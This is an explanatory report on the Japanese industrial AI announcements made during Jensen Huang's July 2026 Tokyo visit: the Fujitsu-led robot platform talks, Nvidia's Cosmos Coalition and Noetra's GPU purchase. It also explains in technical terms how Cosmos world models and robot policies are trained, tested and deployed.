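# Japanese manufacturers' AI announcements of July 2026 and Nvidia's partnerships in Japan

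## What was announced in Tokyo on 16 July 2026?

On 16 July 2026 several of Japan's largest industrial companies announced plans to use artificial intelligence (AI) in robots and other machines. The announcements came during a visit to Tokyo by Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips and publishes AI models and software for robots. They covered three separate initiatives, all of which involve Nvidia's technology. Fujitsu, a Japanese information technology company, opened talks with three robot makers about a shared system for controlling robots. Nvidia named 22 Japanese organisations that intend to join its Cosmos Coalition, a group of companies that contribute to and build on its Cosmos AI models. Noetra, a government-backed company, said it would buy 27,500 Nvidia chips for a national computing centre.

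News On Japan's *Japanese Firms Increase Focus on Automation and AI*, an English-language report from the same day, mentions six manufacturers. Fanuc makes factory robots and control equipment for machine tools. Yaskawa Electric makes Motoman robots and electric motors for industrial machinery. The Next Web's *Nvidia signs up Japan’s robotics establishment for its open world models* describes these two companies as the world's largest industrial robot makers by number of machines installed. Kawasaki Heavy Industries builds robots, ships, trains and energy equipment. Hitachi is a conglomerate with businesses in railways, power grids, buildings and computing, and Komatsu makes construction and mining machinery. Fujitsu, unlike the others, mainly sells computing services. In its announcement, Fujitsu (2026) reported 100,000 employees and revenue of 3.5 trillion yen (US$23 billion) in the year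 to March 2026.

Fujitsu and Fanuc both said they were pursuing these plans because of a labour shortage in an ageing Japan, the loss of skilled technicians and stiffer competition from abroad.

### Robots that repeat and robots that adapt

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine that does factory work such as welding, painting, assembly or handling. An engineer teaches a conventional robot a series of positions, and its controller, the computer that turns commands into motor movements, moves the arm through them in the same order every time. This works well as long as each part arrives in the same place. If a part arrives turned by a few degrees, the arm still goes to the stored position and misses, unless someone has added a sensor and written a routine for that case. Robot makers have traditionally built their own controllers, each with its own programming language,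 so a program for a Fanuc arm will not run as is on a Yaskawa one.

Physical AI is AI that senses the real world and acts in it through a robot, vehicle or other machine. Such a robot works in a repeating loop instead of following a stored path. A camera takes an image, and a trained model uses it, often together with a spoken or typed instruction, to work out the next short movement. The controller carries out that movement, and the camera takes another image. If a part has shifted in the meantime, the next movement can allow for it. In *'Japan's excellence is a philosophy, a way of life'*, written for the Associated Press, Kageyama (2026) described robots that "can think on their own". In plainer terms, the robot calculates its movements on the spot rather than following a program written beforehand. The calculation can be wrong, which is a different kind of failure from a preprogrammed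 arm reaching for a part that is not there.

Nvidia uses the term more loosely. Its Japanese examples include software that analyses video for safety on construction sites, and such software may observe without moving anything.

Training a model from scratch to control a robot takes a lot of data, and data from real robots is slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore often start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to a particular task. Nvidia's Cosmos models are foundation models that also serve as world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action such as a gripper pulling the lowest box out of a stack. Developers train and run most such models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that were first designed to draw images and can do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia publishes the Cosmos models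 for others to build on, and it sells GPUs.

### Huang's visit

Huang's first stop after landing, on the afternoon of Wednesday 15 July, was an event for developers at Happo-en, a traditional garden in Tokyo. According to Nvidia's blog, they were using the company's models to build robots that pick things up. Later that day he told reporters that Japan could combine its precision manufacturing with AI, and that robots could "augment the workers you have". Reuters' *Nvidia partners with Japan robotics firms on AI development* (2026) reports that he also attended an event that day held by the games company Sega in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, and had dinner in an izakaya, a Japanese pub. At the dinner, which like the Sega event did not concern factory robots, he hosted more than 30 executives from 16 companies in the chip supply chain, including the equipment maker Tokyo Electron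 and the memory maker Kioxia.

On Thursday 16 July, Huang had lunch with the leaders of Fujitsu and the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, and all five then attended a press event about the Fujitsu-led talks. The same day, he joined Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's minister of economy, trade and industry, at the Prince Park Tower hotel for the launch of the government-backed initiative to which Noetra belongs. He then returned to Happo-en for a reception with start-ups and officials. At some point during his trip, he also met the management of the telecoms company SoftBank Corp.

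Around the time of the visit, Nvidia also announced work with Toyota on driver assistance and factory simulation, with banks such as Mizuho on AI for finance, with Sega on games for a new PC chip, and with the national research institute RIKEN on two supercomputers.

The main press release, in which Nvidia (2026) announced both the coalition's Japanese expansion and the Fujitsu-led project, is datelined "TOKYO, July 15", very probably because of the time difference. The release gives no hour, but Nvidia stamped several companion posts on its blog 4 p.m. Pacific time on 15 July, which was 8 a.m. on 16 July in Tokyo. *Nvidia expands Japan AI partnerships with Kawasaki, Toyota, and industrial leaders* (Chen, 2026), which the Taipei trade paper DIGITIMES posted just before noon on 16 July, also dates the partnerships to that day.

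### How firm the commitments are

The table shows where each of the six manufacturers appears.

| Manufacturer | Fujitsu-led talks | Cosmos Coalition | Nvidia's release on Noetra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Leads them | Intends to join | Not named |
| Fanuc | Takes part | Intends to join | Not named |
| Yaskawa Electric | Takes part | Intends to join | Not named |
| Kawasaki Heavy Industries | Takes part | Intends to join | Not named |
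| Hitachi | No part announced | Intends to join | Not named |
| Komatsu | No part announced | Missing from Nvidia's list | Not named |

News On Japan and the Chinese outlet TMTPost, in *英伟达与日本企业扩大机器人合作* ("Nvidia and Japanese companies expand robot cooperation"), named Komatsu as a prospective member of the coalition, but Komatsu does not appear in Nvidia's release.

Noetra made the most definite commitment of the day. Reuters reported that it would buy 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, begin construction in April 2027 and start operations in June 2028. In a separate release dated 16 July, Nvidia (2026) put the site's capacity at 140 megawatts and named the industry ministry as a supporter. Neither account gives a price, but outsiders can later check the number of chips and the month construction starts. The other two undertakings include very few details that can be checked this way.

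Fujitsu announced that it had "begun exploring business opportunities" with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki. It plans a collaborative control platform, meaning shared software and hardware interfaces that would connect business systems with different makers' robots. Fujitsu wrote that it "will develop" the platform and open it to other companies and research institutions, but it promised nothing on behalf of its partners. Fanuc (2026) was more cautious, stating that it had agreed with Fujitsu "to begin discussions on potential business collaboration".

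Kageyama reported that the executives at the press event had not decided on a joint venture, though one could follow, and that they expected a first phase of the collaboration "later this year". They gave no date for the arrival of such robots in daily life. Fujitsu, Fanuc and Nvidia disclosed no sums of money or binding terms in their announcements of the talks. Nvidia wrote on its blog that each of the four companies at the lunch was "announcing its commitment" to building on the Nvidia platform. Fujitsu and Fanuc both wrote that they would use Nvidia's technology, which supports part of this claim, but the companies' own statements do not show that the four have committed to a joint product.

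The coalition is younger than its long list of names might suggest. Nvidia (2026) launched it on 1 June 2026, together with a new generation of Cosmos models. The first members included the robotics companies Agile Robots and Skild AI and the video-generation company Runway. Six weeks later came the Japanese expansion. Besides the five manufacturers in the table, Nvidia listed:

- the large companies Honda R&D, Kubota (farm machinery), NEC, SoftBank Corp. and Sony Group, and the trading houses Mitsui & Co. and Mitsubishi Corp.;
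- the younger robotics, AI and self-driving companies Enactic, GROOVE X, Mujin, Preferred Networks, Telexistence, TIER IV and Turing;
- AIRoA, TRON K.K. and the cloud-services company Classmethod.

Nvidia said that all 22 "intend to join" the coalition. The Next Web noted at the time that nobody had disclosed a binding commitment or any transfer of money in either direction. Caution is also warranted because the statement of intent comes from Nvidia. Neither Fujitsu nor Fanuc mentioned the coalition in its own announcement on 16 July. Some news coverage made the commitment sound firmer than Nvidia had. TMTPost, for instance, reported that Fujitsu, Fanuc, Kawasaki and Yaskawa "will join" (将加入).

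It is also unclear how much a company commits to by joining. Nvidia wrote that members "can contribute to and build on" its platform of models, datasets, data preparation software and development frameworks. The release sets no fee or minimum contribution and does not bar members from using a competitor's models. A robot maker could probably join, try out Cosmos in a laboratory and leave its products unchanged. The Next Web still considered the list significant because Fanuc and Yaskawa have spent decades running proprietary control systems and have now joined a group organised around another company's models. That seems a fair reading of the direction in which they are moving, but it gives little indication of how far they will go.

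Nvidia also described work that companies already have under way. It said Hitachi is "using" Cosmos and related technology for research and development. In a companion release on language models, Nvidia (2026) also listed Hitachi among the companies building Japanese-language applications. Kubota is only "exploring" the use of Cosmos for autonomous farming. Nvidia described two companies' work in stronger terms in the press release than on its blog. According to the release, Kawasaki "is applying" Nvidia's technology in healthcare, but the blog says it "plans to use" the technology to develop surgical support functions and hospital robots. The construction company Shimizu is "using" Nvidia's video software for site safety in the release and "piloting" it on the blog. Both versions can be accurate, since a pilot is a use and a company can apply one tool while planning to adopt others. But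 someone who read only the release would think more of the work was finished than is the case.

Classmethod, a Tokyo company that helps businesses run their systems on Amazon's cloud, is the only one of the 22 known to have confirmed that it "has joined" the coalition. By its account, members contribute models, research findings and evaluation methods, and they use Nvidia's training tools and cloud computing for large-scale training, a more reciprocal arrangement than Nvidia's release conveys. Classmethod plans to start with factory trials in which Cosmos and Nvidia's video-search software interpret camera and sensor data and link it to decisions on the site. It would then share what it learns about evaluation and day-to-day operation, within the limits of customer confidentiality. Classmethod does not make robots, and its membership does not indicate what Fanuc or Yaskawa will do. As of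 early December 2026, none of the five manufacturers on the list is known to have made a similar confirmation. The models have also changed since the announcement. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) already featured Cosmos 3.5.

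## How do Nvidia's models and simulators help to control a robot?

Before a downloaded Cosmos model can control a factory arm, engineers have to record examples of the job, train the model on them, test the result in simulation and get it running on a computer near the robot. Picking mixed parts from a bin is a good example because a robot cannot do it by replaying stored positions. Brackets, bolts and housings lie at random angles, partly covering one another, and every pick shifts the rest. Nvidia has documented a simpler job of the same kind in detail, in which an arm picks up and moves objects on a tabletop.

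### World models and robot policies

If sₜ is the state of a scene at time t (where the arm is and how each part lies) and aₜ is an action, a world model gives the probability of each possible next state:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

In the bin example, the action might be closing the gripper around a bracket. A good world model would assign a high probability to the bracket rising with the gripper and a bolt resting on top sliding off. It outputs probabilities because nobody can predict exactly how a heap will settle.

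A robot policy is the model that works out the robot's next movements. Given an observation oₜ (camera images and joint positions) and an instruction ℓ, such as "put the bolts in the left tray", it gives the probability of each possible action:

π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

The observation leaves out part of the state, since no camera shows the parts at the bottom of the bin. Probabilities matter because the same job can be done in more than one way. Suppose two bolts lie side by side, and the person who demonstrated the job took the left one half the time and the right one the other half. A model that produced only the average movement would send the gripper into the gap between them.

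Developers train both kinds of model by adjusting their parameters to make the recorded data as probable as possible. For a world model, they minimise the average of −log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) over the recorded steps, and for a policy that imitates human operators, they minimise the average of −log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ). Neither average measures how often picks succeed. A policy can match the operator closely at almost every step but drift by a few millimetres, reach an arrangement that no recording covers and then fail badly. Developers therefore have to run a policy to find out how good it is.

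### Collecting demonstrations

To provide examples for the bin job, an operator steers the arm by remote control through many picks while cameras film it. For every frame, the software stores the images, the joint and gripper positions, the movement the operator commanded and the instruction. Such datasets can be large. DROID, which Nvidia uses for the tabletop example in its tutorial *Post-Train NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Edge for On-Device Robot Control*, holds 76,000 successful runs across 86 tasks and 564 scenes. The runs total about 350 hours, or roughly 17 seconds each. They all come from the same robot design, a Franka Panda arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper.

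Nvidia's engineers remove idle frames and failed attempts from the data before training the policy, because the policy would learn to imitate them. They kept failures in the robot data used to train the underlying world model, which has to predict what happens when a grip slips as well as when it holds.

Nvidia says TRON K.K., one of the 22 Japanese organisations on Nvidia's coalition list, is developing ways to prepare manufacturing data for models used in picking, assembly, inspection and material handling.

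### How Cosmos 3 works

Cosmos 3, which Nvidia launched in June 2026, can act as a world model or a robot policy and can answer questions about images. Nvidia's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), explains how a single network does all three.

The network converts everything into tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for a piece of text, a patch of video or a movement. It processes them with a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. A transformer updates each token using information from the others, through an operation called attention. Nvidia calls the design a mixture of transformers because every layer has two separate sets of parameters. One set, the reasoner, predicts the next word from text and images, as an ordinary vision-language model does. The other, the generator, produces images, video, sound and movements.

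The generator's tokens can attend to the reasoner's, but not the other way around. In the bin job, the instruction and the reasoner's analysis of the camera image would shape the generated movement, but the generator's unfinished drafts could not change how the reasoner processes the instruction.

Those drafts begin as random noise. To train the generator, developers take a clean example x₀, such as the tokens for a recorded grasp, and mix it with noise ε:

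x(σ) = σε + (1 − σ)x₀

Here σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The generator has to estimate the difference between the noise and the clean example, and training minimises the mean squared error of that estimate v:

‖v(x(σ), σ, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

The symbol c stands for all the generator's noise-free inputs, such as the instruction and the current camera image. To produce a new movement, the software starts from pure noise and uses the estimates to remove the noise step by step. This squared error replaces log-probabilities, which are hard to calculate for video. The generator still samples from a distribution, so it can reach for the left bolt or the right one rather than the gap between them.

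The network's job depends on which tokens are clean. If the movements are clean and the future video is noisy, it works as a world model, predicting what the cameras will show after a given movement. If the video is clean and the movements are noisy, it infers which movement led from one frame to the next. If both are noisy, it works as a policy, producing a movement and a forecast of the result.

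For a single arm with a gripper, the base model describes each movement with ten numbers: three for the change in the wrist's position, six for its rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. Each type of robot has its own small input and output layers, which convert its numbers to and from the form the shared network uses.

Nvidia makes the model in three sizes: Super has 64 billion parameters, Nano 16 billion and Edge 4 billion. Nvidia's *Model Matrix* recommends data-centre GPUs for Super, a workstation or data centre for Nano, and mainly on-board computers for Edge. Nvidia started the two larger models from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but trained the language model inside Edge from scratch.

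Nvidia used 61,300 hours of recordings to add movements to Cosmos's training, but it lists none from arms made by the Japanese companies Fanuc, Yaskawa or Kawasaki. Engineers who want to use Cosmos on one of these arms would have to supply their own recordings. About two thirds of the hours show human hands, filmed by head-mounted cameras, and another 16% come from cars. Robots account for less than 9%, and four fifths of the robot hours come from machines made by one Chinese company, AgiBot. The other robot hours come from Franka, WidowX, Universal Robots and Google robots and from hand-held grippers.

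### Generating more data

Even thousands of real picks will leave out some cases, such as an oily housing, glare from a window or a bin left at an angle. Developers fill these gaps with synthetic data, which they can make in two ways.

A physics simulator calculates motion from equations. Engineers enter the shape, weight and friction of each part, and a physics engine, such as Nvidia's Newton, works out how the parts fall, touch and slide. Engineers can build and run simulated scenes in Isaac Sim, a program in Nvidia's Isaac platform for developing robots. Nvidia's Omniverse is a collection of 3D software that includes the NuRec libraries, which reconstruct real places from sensor recordings. With these tools, a manufacturer can build a digital twin, a simulated copy of a machine, factory or other site that stays close enough to the original for engineers to test changes on it. Nvidia reports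 that Toyota uses Omniverse and Isaac Sim to simulate robot movements and factory operations.

A world model can start from a photograph of the bin and generate video of what might happen next, without a table of weights and friction. It can also restyle footage from a physics simulator. Engineers reduce the simulated video to outlines or depth, and Cosmos fills in realistic surfaces and lighting. One simulated pick can then yield many versions, with shiny parts, dusty parts or a darker room. Since the shapes stay roughly where they were, the movements recorded in the simulator still fit the new video.

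Super keeps objects only roughly where the simulator placed them, which matters for a gripper that has to land within a few millimetres. In a test on 600 clips, a third of them of robot arms, the outlines of objects in Super's videos overlapped with those in the reference videos by 71% on average. The software that draws the outlines probably causes some of the mismatch, but engineers would be unwise to assume that a restyled bolt lies exactly where the simulated one did.

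In the tutorial, Nvidia reports that the agricultural robotics company Aigen used Cosmos to generate synthetic training data with variations of crops and weeds. According to Nvidia, Aigen's weeding system achieved "strong performance" with real images making up only 1% of the training data, but the tutorial gives no figure for that performance.

Nvidia used Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 396 filmed scenes with events such as collisions and flowing liquids, to test how well Cosmos 3 predicts the physical world. The model continues each scene, and software compares its video with the real footage. A score of 100 would mean that the two match as closely as two real recordings of the same event do. From a single image, Cosmos 3 Super scored 43.8 and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.3. From three seconds of video, Super scored 59.7. Super was the best model in the comparison, but it was still far from reproducing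 what real objects do.

A second test was closer to the bin job. Nvidia gave the model one camera frame from the DROID recordings and the next 16 arm movements, and had it predict the next 16 frames. Nvidia scored the predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how closely two images match pixel by pixel. Super scored 26.0 decibels and Ctrl-World, a rival model, scored 23.0, which means Super had roughly half the squared error. The score may still be a poor measure of grasping, because a bolt fills only a small part of the picture. A model could be wrong about whether the bolt slips from the gripper and still score almost as high.

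In the model card for *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), Nvidia warns users not to treat the model's output as a physically accurate simulation. Its known faults include unrealistic collisions and objects that vanish or change shape. For the bin, this suggests using the physics engine where contact forces matter and the world model where variety in appearance matters.

### Training a policy and adapting it to one arm

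Post-training is further training that adapts a general model to a particular robot, task or site. To adapt a model to a Yaskawa arm, for example, a factory's engineers have to specify how many joints the arm has, where the cameras are and how to scale the movements. They then train the model on an operator's demonstrations until it produces similar movements.

In Nvidia's tabletop version, the policy receives one image from a camera on the wrist, two from cameras beside the robot, and the measured positions of the joints and gripper. It produces the next 32 positions in one batch. At 15 positions a second, a batch covers just over two seconds of movement.

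Nvidia argues that a world model is a better starting point for a robot's control policy than the usual choice, a vision-language model. Many policies that follow instructions begin as a vision-language model, to which developers add a part that outputs movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The original vision-language model contains plenty of information about what a bolt looks like but very little about what happens when a gripper closes on one. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a model trained to predict video has already learned something about such interactions, and should therefore need fewer demonstrations for a new arm and cope better with unfamiliar scenes. The drawback is size, since the policy has to include a whole video generator. Each new type of robot also still needs its own post-training run.

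Nvidia wrote in its Tokyo press release that developers can adapt Cosmos 3 Edge to specific robots, vehicles, sensors and environments "in about a day". The release gives no details about the hardware, the amount of data or how well the adapted model should work.

Nvidia's tutorial for the same model describes a run of 60,000 training iterations on 256 of its GB200 GPUs, which took about 68 hours, or some 17,400 GPU-hours. But the tutorial's list of settings gives 10,000 iterations, which would take about 11 hours at the same pace. "About a day" is therefore believable for a company with 256 of these GPUs. On a single one, even the shorter run would take about four months. A factory with one arm and a few hours of recordings might get by with much less computing, but Nvidia's example does not show how well that would work. The day also excludes the time that operators spend on demonstrations.

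There is better evidence that earlier training on movements speeds up adaptation. The *Cosmos 3* report compares two versions of Nano on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks with a robot that was new to the model. One version had already trained on movements from people, cars and other robots, and the other had trained only on images, video and sound. After 500 iterations of post-training, the version trained on movements succeeded in 24.6% of 500 attempts and the other in none. After 2,000 iterations, the gap had nearly closed, with scores of 97.4% and 95.2%.

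### Testing in simulation

Before the new policy controls a real arm, engineers can test it on a simulated bin of parts. The simulator renders the camera images, the policy returns a batch of movements, the simulated arm carries them out, and the simulator renders the next images. Errors can build up in this loop as they would on the factory floor. Engineers can run many trials at once, with no real parts to clear up afterwards.

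Simulation-to-real transfer means training or testing a robot in simulation and then using the result on the physical machine. This is usually difficult because simulated friction, lighting and camera noise never quite match the real ones. Developers often vary these at random during training so that the robot's control policy does not depend on any single value. A policy that scores well in simulation still needs careful physical trials, where its success rate can be quite different.

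Nvidia's main test of this kind is RoboLab, a benchmark from its own research group that runs on Isaac software. It contains 120 tasks, each with a vague, a default and a specific version of the instruction. The *Cosmos 3* report gives the following success rates for policies that had all trained on DROID data:

| Policy | Vague instruction | Default instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
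| Cosmos 3 Nano | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano without the earlier training on movements | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% |

π0.5 is a VLA from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. GR00T is Nvidia's own family of open robot models within Isaac, and it has a place in the sequence as an alternative to Cosmos at the policy stage. The Japanese company Enactic, for example, is adapting GR00T for robots that help to care for elderly people. Its low score here applies to one version on one type of arm.

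Nano had the highest score in the table but still failed at most of the tasks. On the most complex tasks, it succeeded 29.4% of the time with specific instructions and 4.1% with vague ones. A worker at the bin would do better to ask for "the long bolts in the left tray" than to ask the robot to tidy up.

The results only partly support Nvidia's argument for world models. The two versions of Nano have the same architecture, but only one went through an earlier stage of training on movements from many sources. The rise from 28.1% to 36.8% is therefore evidence for that training, although *Beyond VLAs* calls it "clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture". Without that stage, Nano was level with π0.5, an established robot model, on default instructions, despite having trained on no robots other than DROID's. Video training may explain this, but the two models differ in too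 many other ways to be sure.

The Edge model is small enough to run on the robot, but it succeeded over a third less often than the larger Nano model. According to the Nvidia tutorial, Edge succeeded in 22.9% of RoboLab attempts and Nano in 36.8%.

When it launched Cosmos 3, Nvidia also wrote that the model ranked first among open models on RoboArena, where volunteers compare two policies on physical robots without knowing which is which. The lead was too small to show which policy was better. On 30 May 2026, Nano had a rating of 1,870 after only 20 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 122, and the runner-up, Spirit v1.6, had 1,785 after 157 comparisons. Nano also came first on MolmoSpaces, another simulated benchmark, on 20 June, with a success rate of 39.0%. Nvidia used the same model for all three benchmarks without tuning it for any of them, which makes the overall result more convincing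 than any single ranking. Nvidia had moved on to Cosmos 3.5 by October, so these rankings describe the early summer of 2026.

### Running the policy beside the controller

The last step is to put the policy on an edge computer, which is a computer in or near the robot. Nvidia's line of small edge computers is called Jetson, and Nvidia recommends the Jetson Thor generation for robot policies. Nvidia made the Cosmos 3 Edge model to fit on Jetson Thor. It announced the model during Huang's visit to Tokyo and released it on 20 July.

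The memory that the model's weights need is easy to estimate. Edge has about 4 billion parameters, and a byte is 8 bits:

- At 16 bits per parameter, 4 billion × 2 bytes = 8 gigabytes (GB).
- At 8 bits per parameter, 4 billion × 1 byte = 4 GB.
- At 4 bits per parameter, 4 billion × ½ byte = 2 GB.

The download is slightly larger, at 9.2 GB according to the file listing of NVIDIA's *Cosmos3-Edge*, partly because "4 billion" is a rounded number. A running model also needs memory for camera images and intermediate results, and Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Edge* lists 32 GB for this model.

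The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are theoretical for now. Storing each parameter with fewer bits saves memory and often time, but it rounds the numbers and can make the output less accurate. Nvidia says in the policy's model card that it has tested only the 16-bit version and does not officially support the others. It does offer 4-bit versions of larger Cosmos models, which *Develop Physical AI Reasoning, World, and Action Models with NVIDIA Cosmos 3* describes as up to twice as fast. The 4-bit version in Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Nano* runs on Jetson Thor, but it answers questions about images and does not move a robot.

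Speed is a tighter limit than memory. If the policy plans 32 positions and the arm uses 15 a second, the computer has 2.13 seconds to prepare the next batch before the arm runs out. If the arm uses only 5 a second, the computer has 6.4 seconds. Nvidia timed the Edge policy on four Jetson Thor modules:

| Module | Median time per batch | Fast enough at 15 positions a second? | Fast enough at 5 a second? |
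|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 (128 GB) | 1.53 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| T4000 (64 GB) | 2.21 seconds | No, just short | Yes |
| T3000 (32 GB, emulated) | 2.63 seconds | No | Yes |
| T2000 (16 GB) | 5.20 seconds | No | Yes |

Only the largest module kept up at the higher rate. Nvidia had promoted Edge in Tokyo particularly for the new T2000 and T3000. Those two can run the policy, but the arm would have to move in slower or coarser steps.

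Even with the T5000, the arm would be slow to react. If a bolt rolled away just after the cameras had taken their images, the computer would finish its current batch before taking new images and calculating again, so the correction would arrive about three seconds after the bolt moved. The sample program in Nvidia's tutorial carries out the first 16 positions of each batch, which last 1.07 seconds, and then requests more. Each request takes 1.53 seconds, so the arm would have to pause. To move continuously, as Nvidia describes, the arm must use more of each batch while the computer works on the next.

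The robot keeps its conventional controller partly because a model that needs over a second to produce an output could not correct the motors fast enough. The policy supplies target positions a few times a second, and the controller drives the motors towards them, typically making hundreds of small corrections a second or more.

If the policy runs on a computer next to the robot rather than in a data centre, the arm doesn't depend on an outside network. At 15 positions a second, the controller needs a new one every 67 milliseconds. If each position had to cross a network separately, any late message would make the arm hesitate. Sending positions in batches allows for short delays, but a longer interruption would still stop the arm in the middle of a pick. Using a nearby computer also means that pictures of the factory need not leave the building.

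Average delay is a weaker argument for local computing with this model. In a separate Nvidia test with other settings, the T5000 took 6.3 seconds to plan 16 positions, while an H100, a data-centre GPU, took 1.4 seconds. Even if the network added a tenth of a second, the H100 would finish much sooner. A factory can also install a workstation beside the robot, as Nvidia's engineers did to run the more accurate Nano policy.

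The small computers are far too slow to generate video as a simulator would. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the base model's card, reports that a T5000 needed 137.5 seconds to generate 189 frames, about eight seconds of video at 24 frames a second. The policy is quicker because it removes the noise in 4 steps instead of 50 and turns its forecast into viewable video only on request. In the bin job, larger machines would therefore still generate the synthetic data.

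### Watching the work area

Metropolis, the remaining product in Nvidia's Japanese announcements, is software for building systems that analyse video, often from fixed cameras. Nvidia calls these systems vision AI agents. Metropolis does not control the arm, but a system built with it could watch the area around the bin and warn staff when someone steps too close or when parts pile up at the next station. Cosmos can supply the model that interprets the video.

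Nvidia's claim of a sixfold speedup applies to this product, not to training robots. Nvidia wrote on its blog that building a video agent can take thousands of developer hours, from collecting data to putting the system into service. It has published more than 80 "skills" that help AI coding agents do parts of that work, and it says they speed up the process "by at least 6x".

Neither the blog post nor the press release explains how Nvidia arrived at that number. They do not name a project, count the developers or describe what the developers used before. The last omission matters most, because a sixfold gain would be remarkable if the developers already had coding agents, but if they wrote everything by hand, much of the gain would come from coding agents in general, which other companies also sell, rather than from Nvidia's skills. The blog post does give one before-and-after example, in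 which the software company DeepHow is helping the car-parts maker Yazaki North America to cut its time-and-motion studies from weeks to days. However, that is a saving for a customer using a finished system, and it doesn't show how long the system took to build.

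## What do Fujitsu and the three robot makers plan to build together?

Fujitsu wants to connect many robots from competing makers to one another and to the software that a factory, warehouse or hospital already uses to run its business. A policy that picks bolts out of a bin, by contrast, controls only one arm.

### Why mixing makes of robot is expensive

Engineers program Fanuc's robots in languages called TP and Karel, Yaskawa's in INFORM and Kawasaki's in AS. Fanuc's controllers represent a gripper's orientation as rotations about the x, y and z axes, while Kawasaki's use rotations about z, y and then z again, so the same three numbers would tilt the two grippers differently. Each maker also has its own error codes, safety settings and connections for tools and sensors.

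A site that buys robots from several makers usually hires a system integrator, a company that writes software to make the machines work together. Suppose a hospital has three business systems (for patient records, pharmacy stock and the laboratory) and four makes of robot. If every system sends jobs directly to every make, the integrator has to write and maintain 3 × 4 = 12 connections. If each system and each make connects once to a shared platform, the integrator needs only 3 + 4 = 7. A fifth make of robot would then add one connection instead of three.

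AI does not remove this work. Fujisoft's leaflet *2台のアームロボットによる協調動作（ティーチングレスの実現）* ("Coordinated movement of two robot arms without teaching") describes a research system in which generative AI turns a spoken request, such as "put A in the basket", into movements for two arms. Nobody has to teach the arms their positions, but Fujisoft's engineers would still have to build an interface before the system could control another robot model.

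### From business software to robot commands

In its July announcement, Fujitsu gave more detail on what its collaborative control platform should do than on how the parts would fit together. But the functions fall into a rough order, from an office computer down to a motor.

The business software is at the top and holds a company's orders, stock levels and production targets. Takahito Tokita, Fujitsu's chief executive, said the platform would allow the "vertical integration of robots and business applications". A planning layer would turn the orders into jobs and decide which machine does each one and when.

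Fujitsu plans to use Nvidia's Cosmos in what it calls its socio-physical simulations, to predict what will happen across a whole site. It would use Omniverse, Isaac and the Newton physics engine to train and test individual robots in simulation before they start real work.

The platform also has to keep the robots out of each other's way, and Fujitsu was working on this before July. Fujitsu (2025) announced a "spatial world model" in December, which predicts how the people, robots and objects in a space will behave. Fujitsu's *spatial world model*, a page on its research site, explains that physical AI mostly works in well-organised factories and warehouses, because people in offices and shops move unpredictably. People also move unpredictably in hospital corridors.

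In April, Fujitsu (2026) announced the Kozuchi Physical OS, a closely related product, along with a joint research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Physical OS is meant to coordinate several robots according to "operational instructions". It combines what Fujitsu calls brain intelligence, which helps a robot adapt to a task, with spatial intelligence, which gives it information about its surroundings. Fujitsu plans to add the centre's research to the Physical OS gradually, starting in the financial year that began in April 2026. The Physical OS seems very similar to the middle of the July platform, but Fujitsu did not mention it in its July announcement, so it is unclear whether the platform is a new product or a new name for this one.

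The bottom layer is the commands to the robots. Fujitsu said it would develop "hardware interfaces" as well as software, but didn't specify what those interfaces would be. The robot makers' own controllers would presumably still drive the motors.

### What ROS 2 standardises

Part of a common command layer already exists in ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. This open-source software lets robot programs exchange data and commands. Despite its name, it runs on an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Developers divide a robot's software into programs called nodes. A camera node, for example, publishes its images under a named topic, and any other node can subscribe to it regardless of who made the camera.

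ROS 2 has standard formats for common messages. The one for moving an arm lists the arm's joints and then a series of points, each with joint angles and the time the arm should reach them. Programmers whose software produces these messages don't need to know Karel or INFORM, because a driver, a program that links ROS 2 to a particular controller, translates them.

A shared format still does not make movements interchangeable between arms of different sizes. In a simplified arm with two links, the first horizontal and the second vertical, links of 0.7 metres each put the gripper 0.7 metres out and 0.7 metres up. With links of 0.9 and 0.8 metres, the same joint angles put it 0.9 metres out and 0.8 metres up. Planning software can correct for this only if engineers give it an accurate description of each arm.

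ROS 2 also leaves much to the robot makers. It does not specify how a controller drives the motors or stops the arm safely, how often a driver accepts new commands, or which of the robot's functions a programmer can use through the driver. It does not convert a factory's old programs either. Its basic message formats cover data such as joint angles and camera images, but not whole jobs such as taking a blood sample to the laboratory. Somebody has to define those jobs separately, and Fujitsu's platform could add the most by doing so.

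The three makers may not be equally far along in supporting ROS 2. According to Fanuc's *Toward the Realization of Physical AI*, the company writes its own ROS 2 driver, publishes it on the code-sharing site GitHub and supports communication every millisecond. Nvidia's tabletop policy supplies positions far less often, so other software would have to generate the commands in between. Fanuc's controllers can also run programs in Python, the language most AI developers use, without a separate PC. Masahiro Ogawa, Yaskawa's vice chairman, said in Fujitsu's announcement that his company was "advancing ROS 2 compatibility", which suggests the work is unfinished. Kawasaki's president did not mention ROS 2 in his comment, and Fujitsu has not said that the platform will use it.

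### Uses in hospitals, factories and warehouses

In Fujitsu's hospital example, the hospital's own software sends an instruction, the platform makes a plan, and a robot carries medicines or specimens through the building. Fujitsu has given only this outline, so the details below are illustrative.

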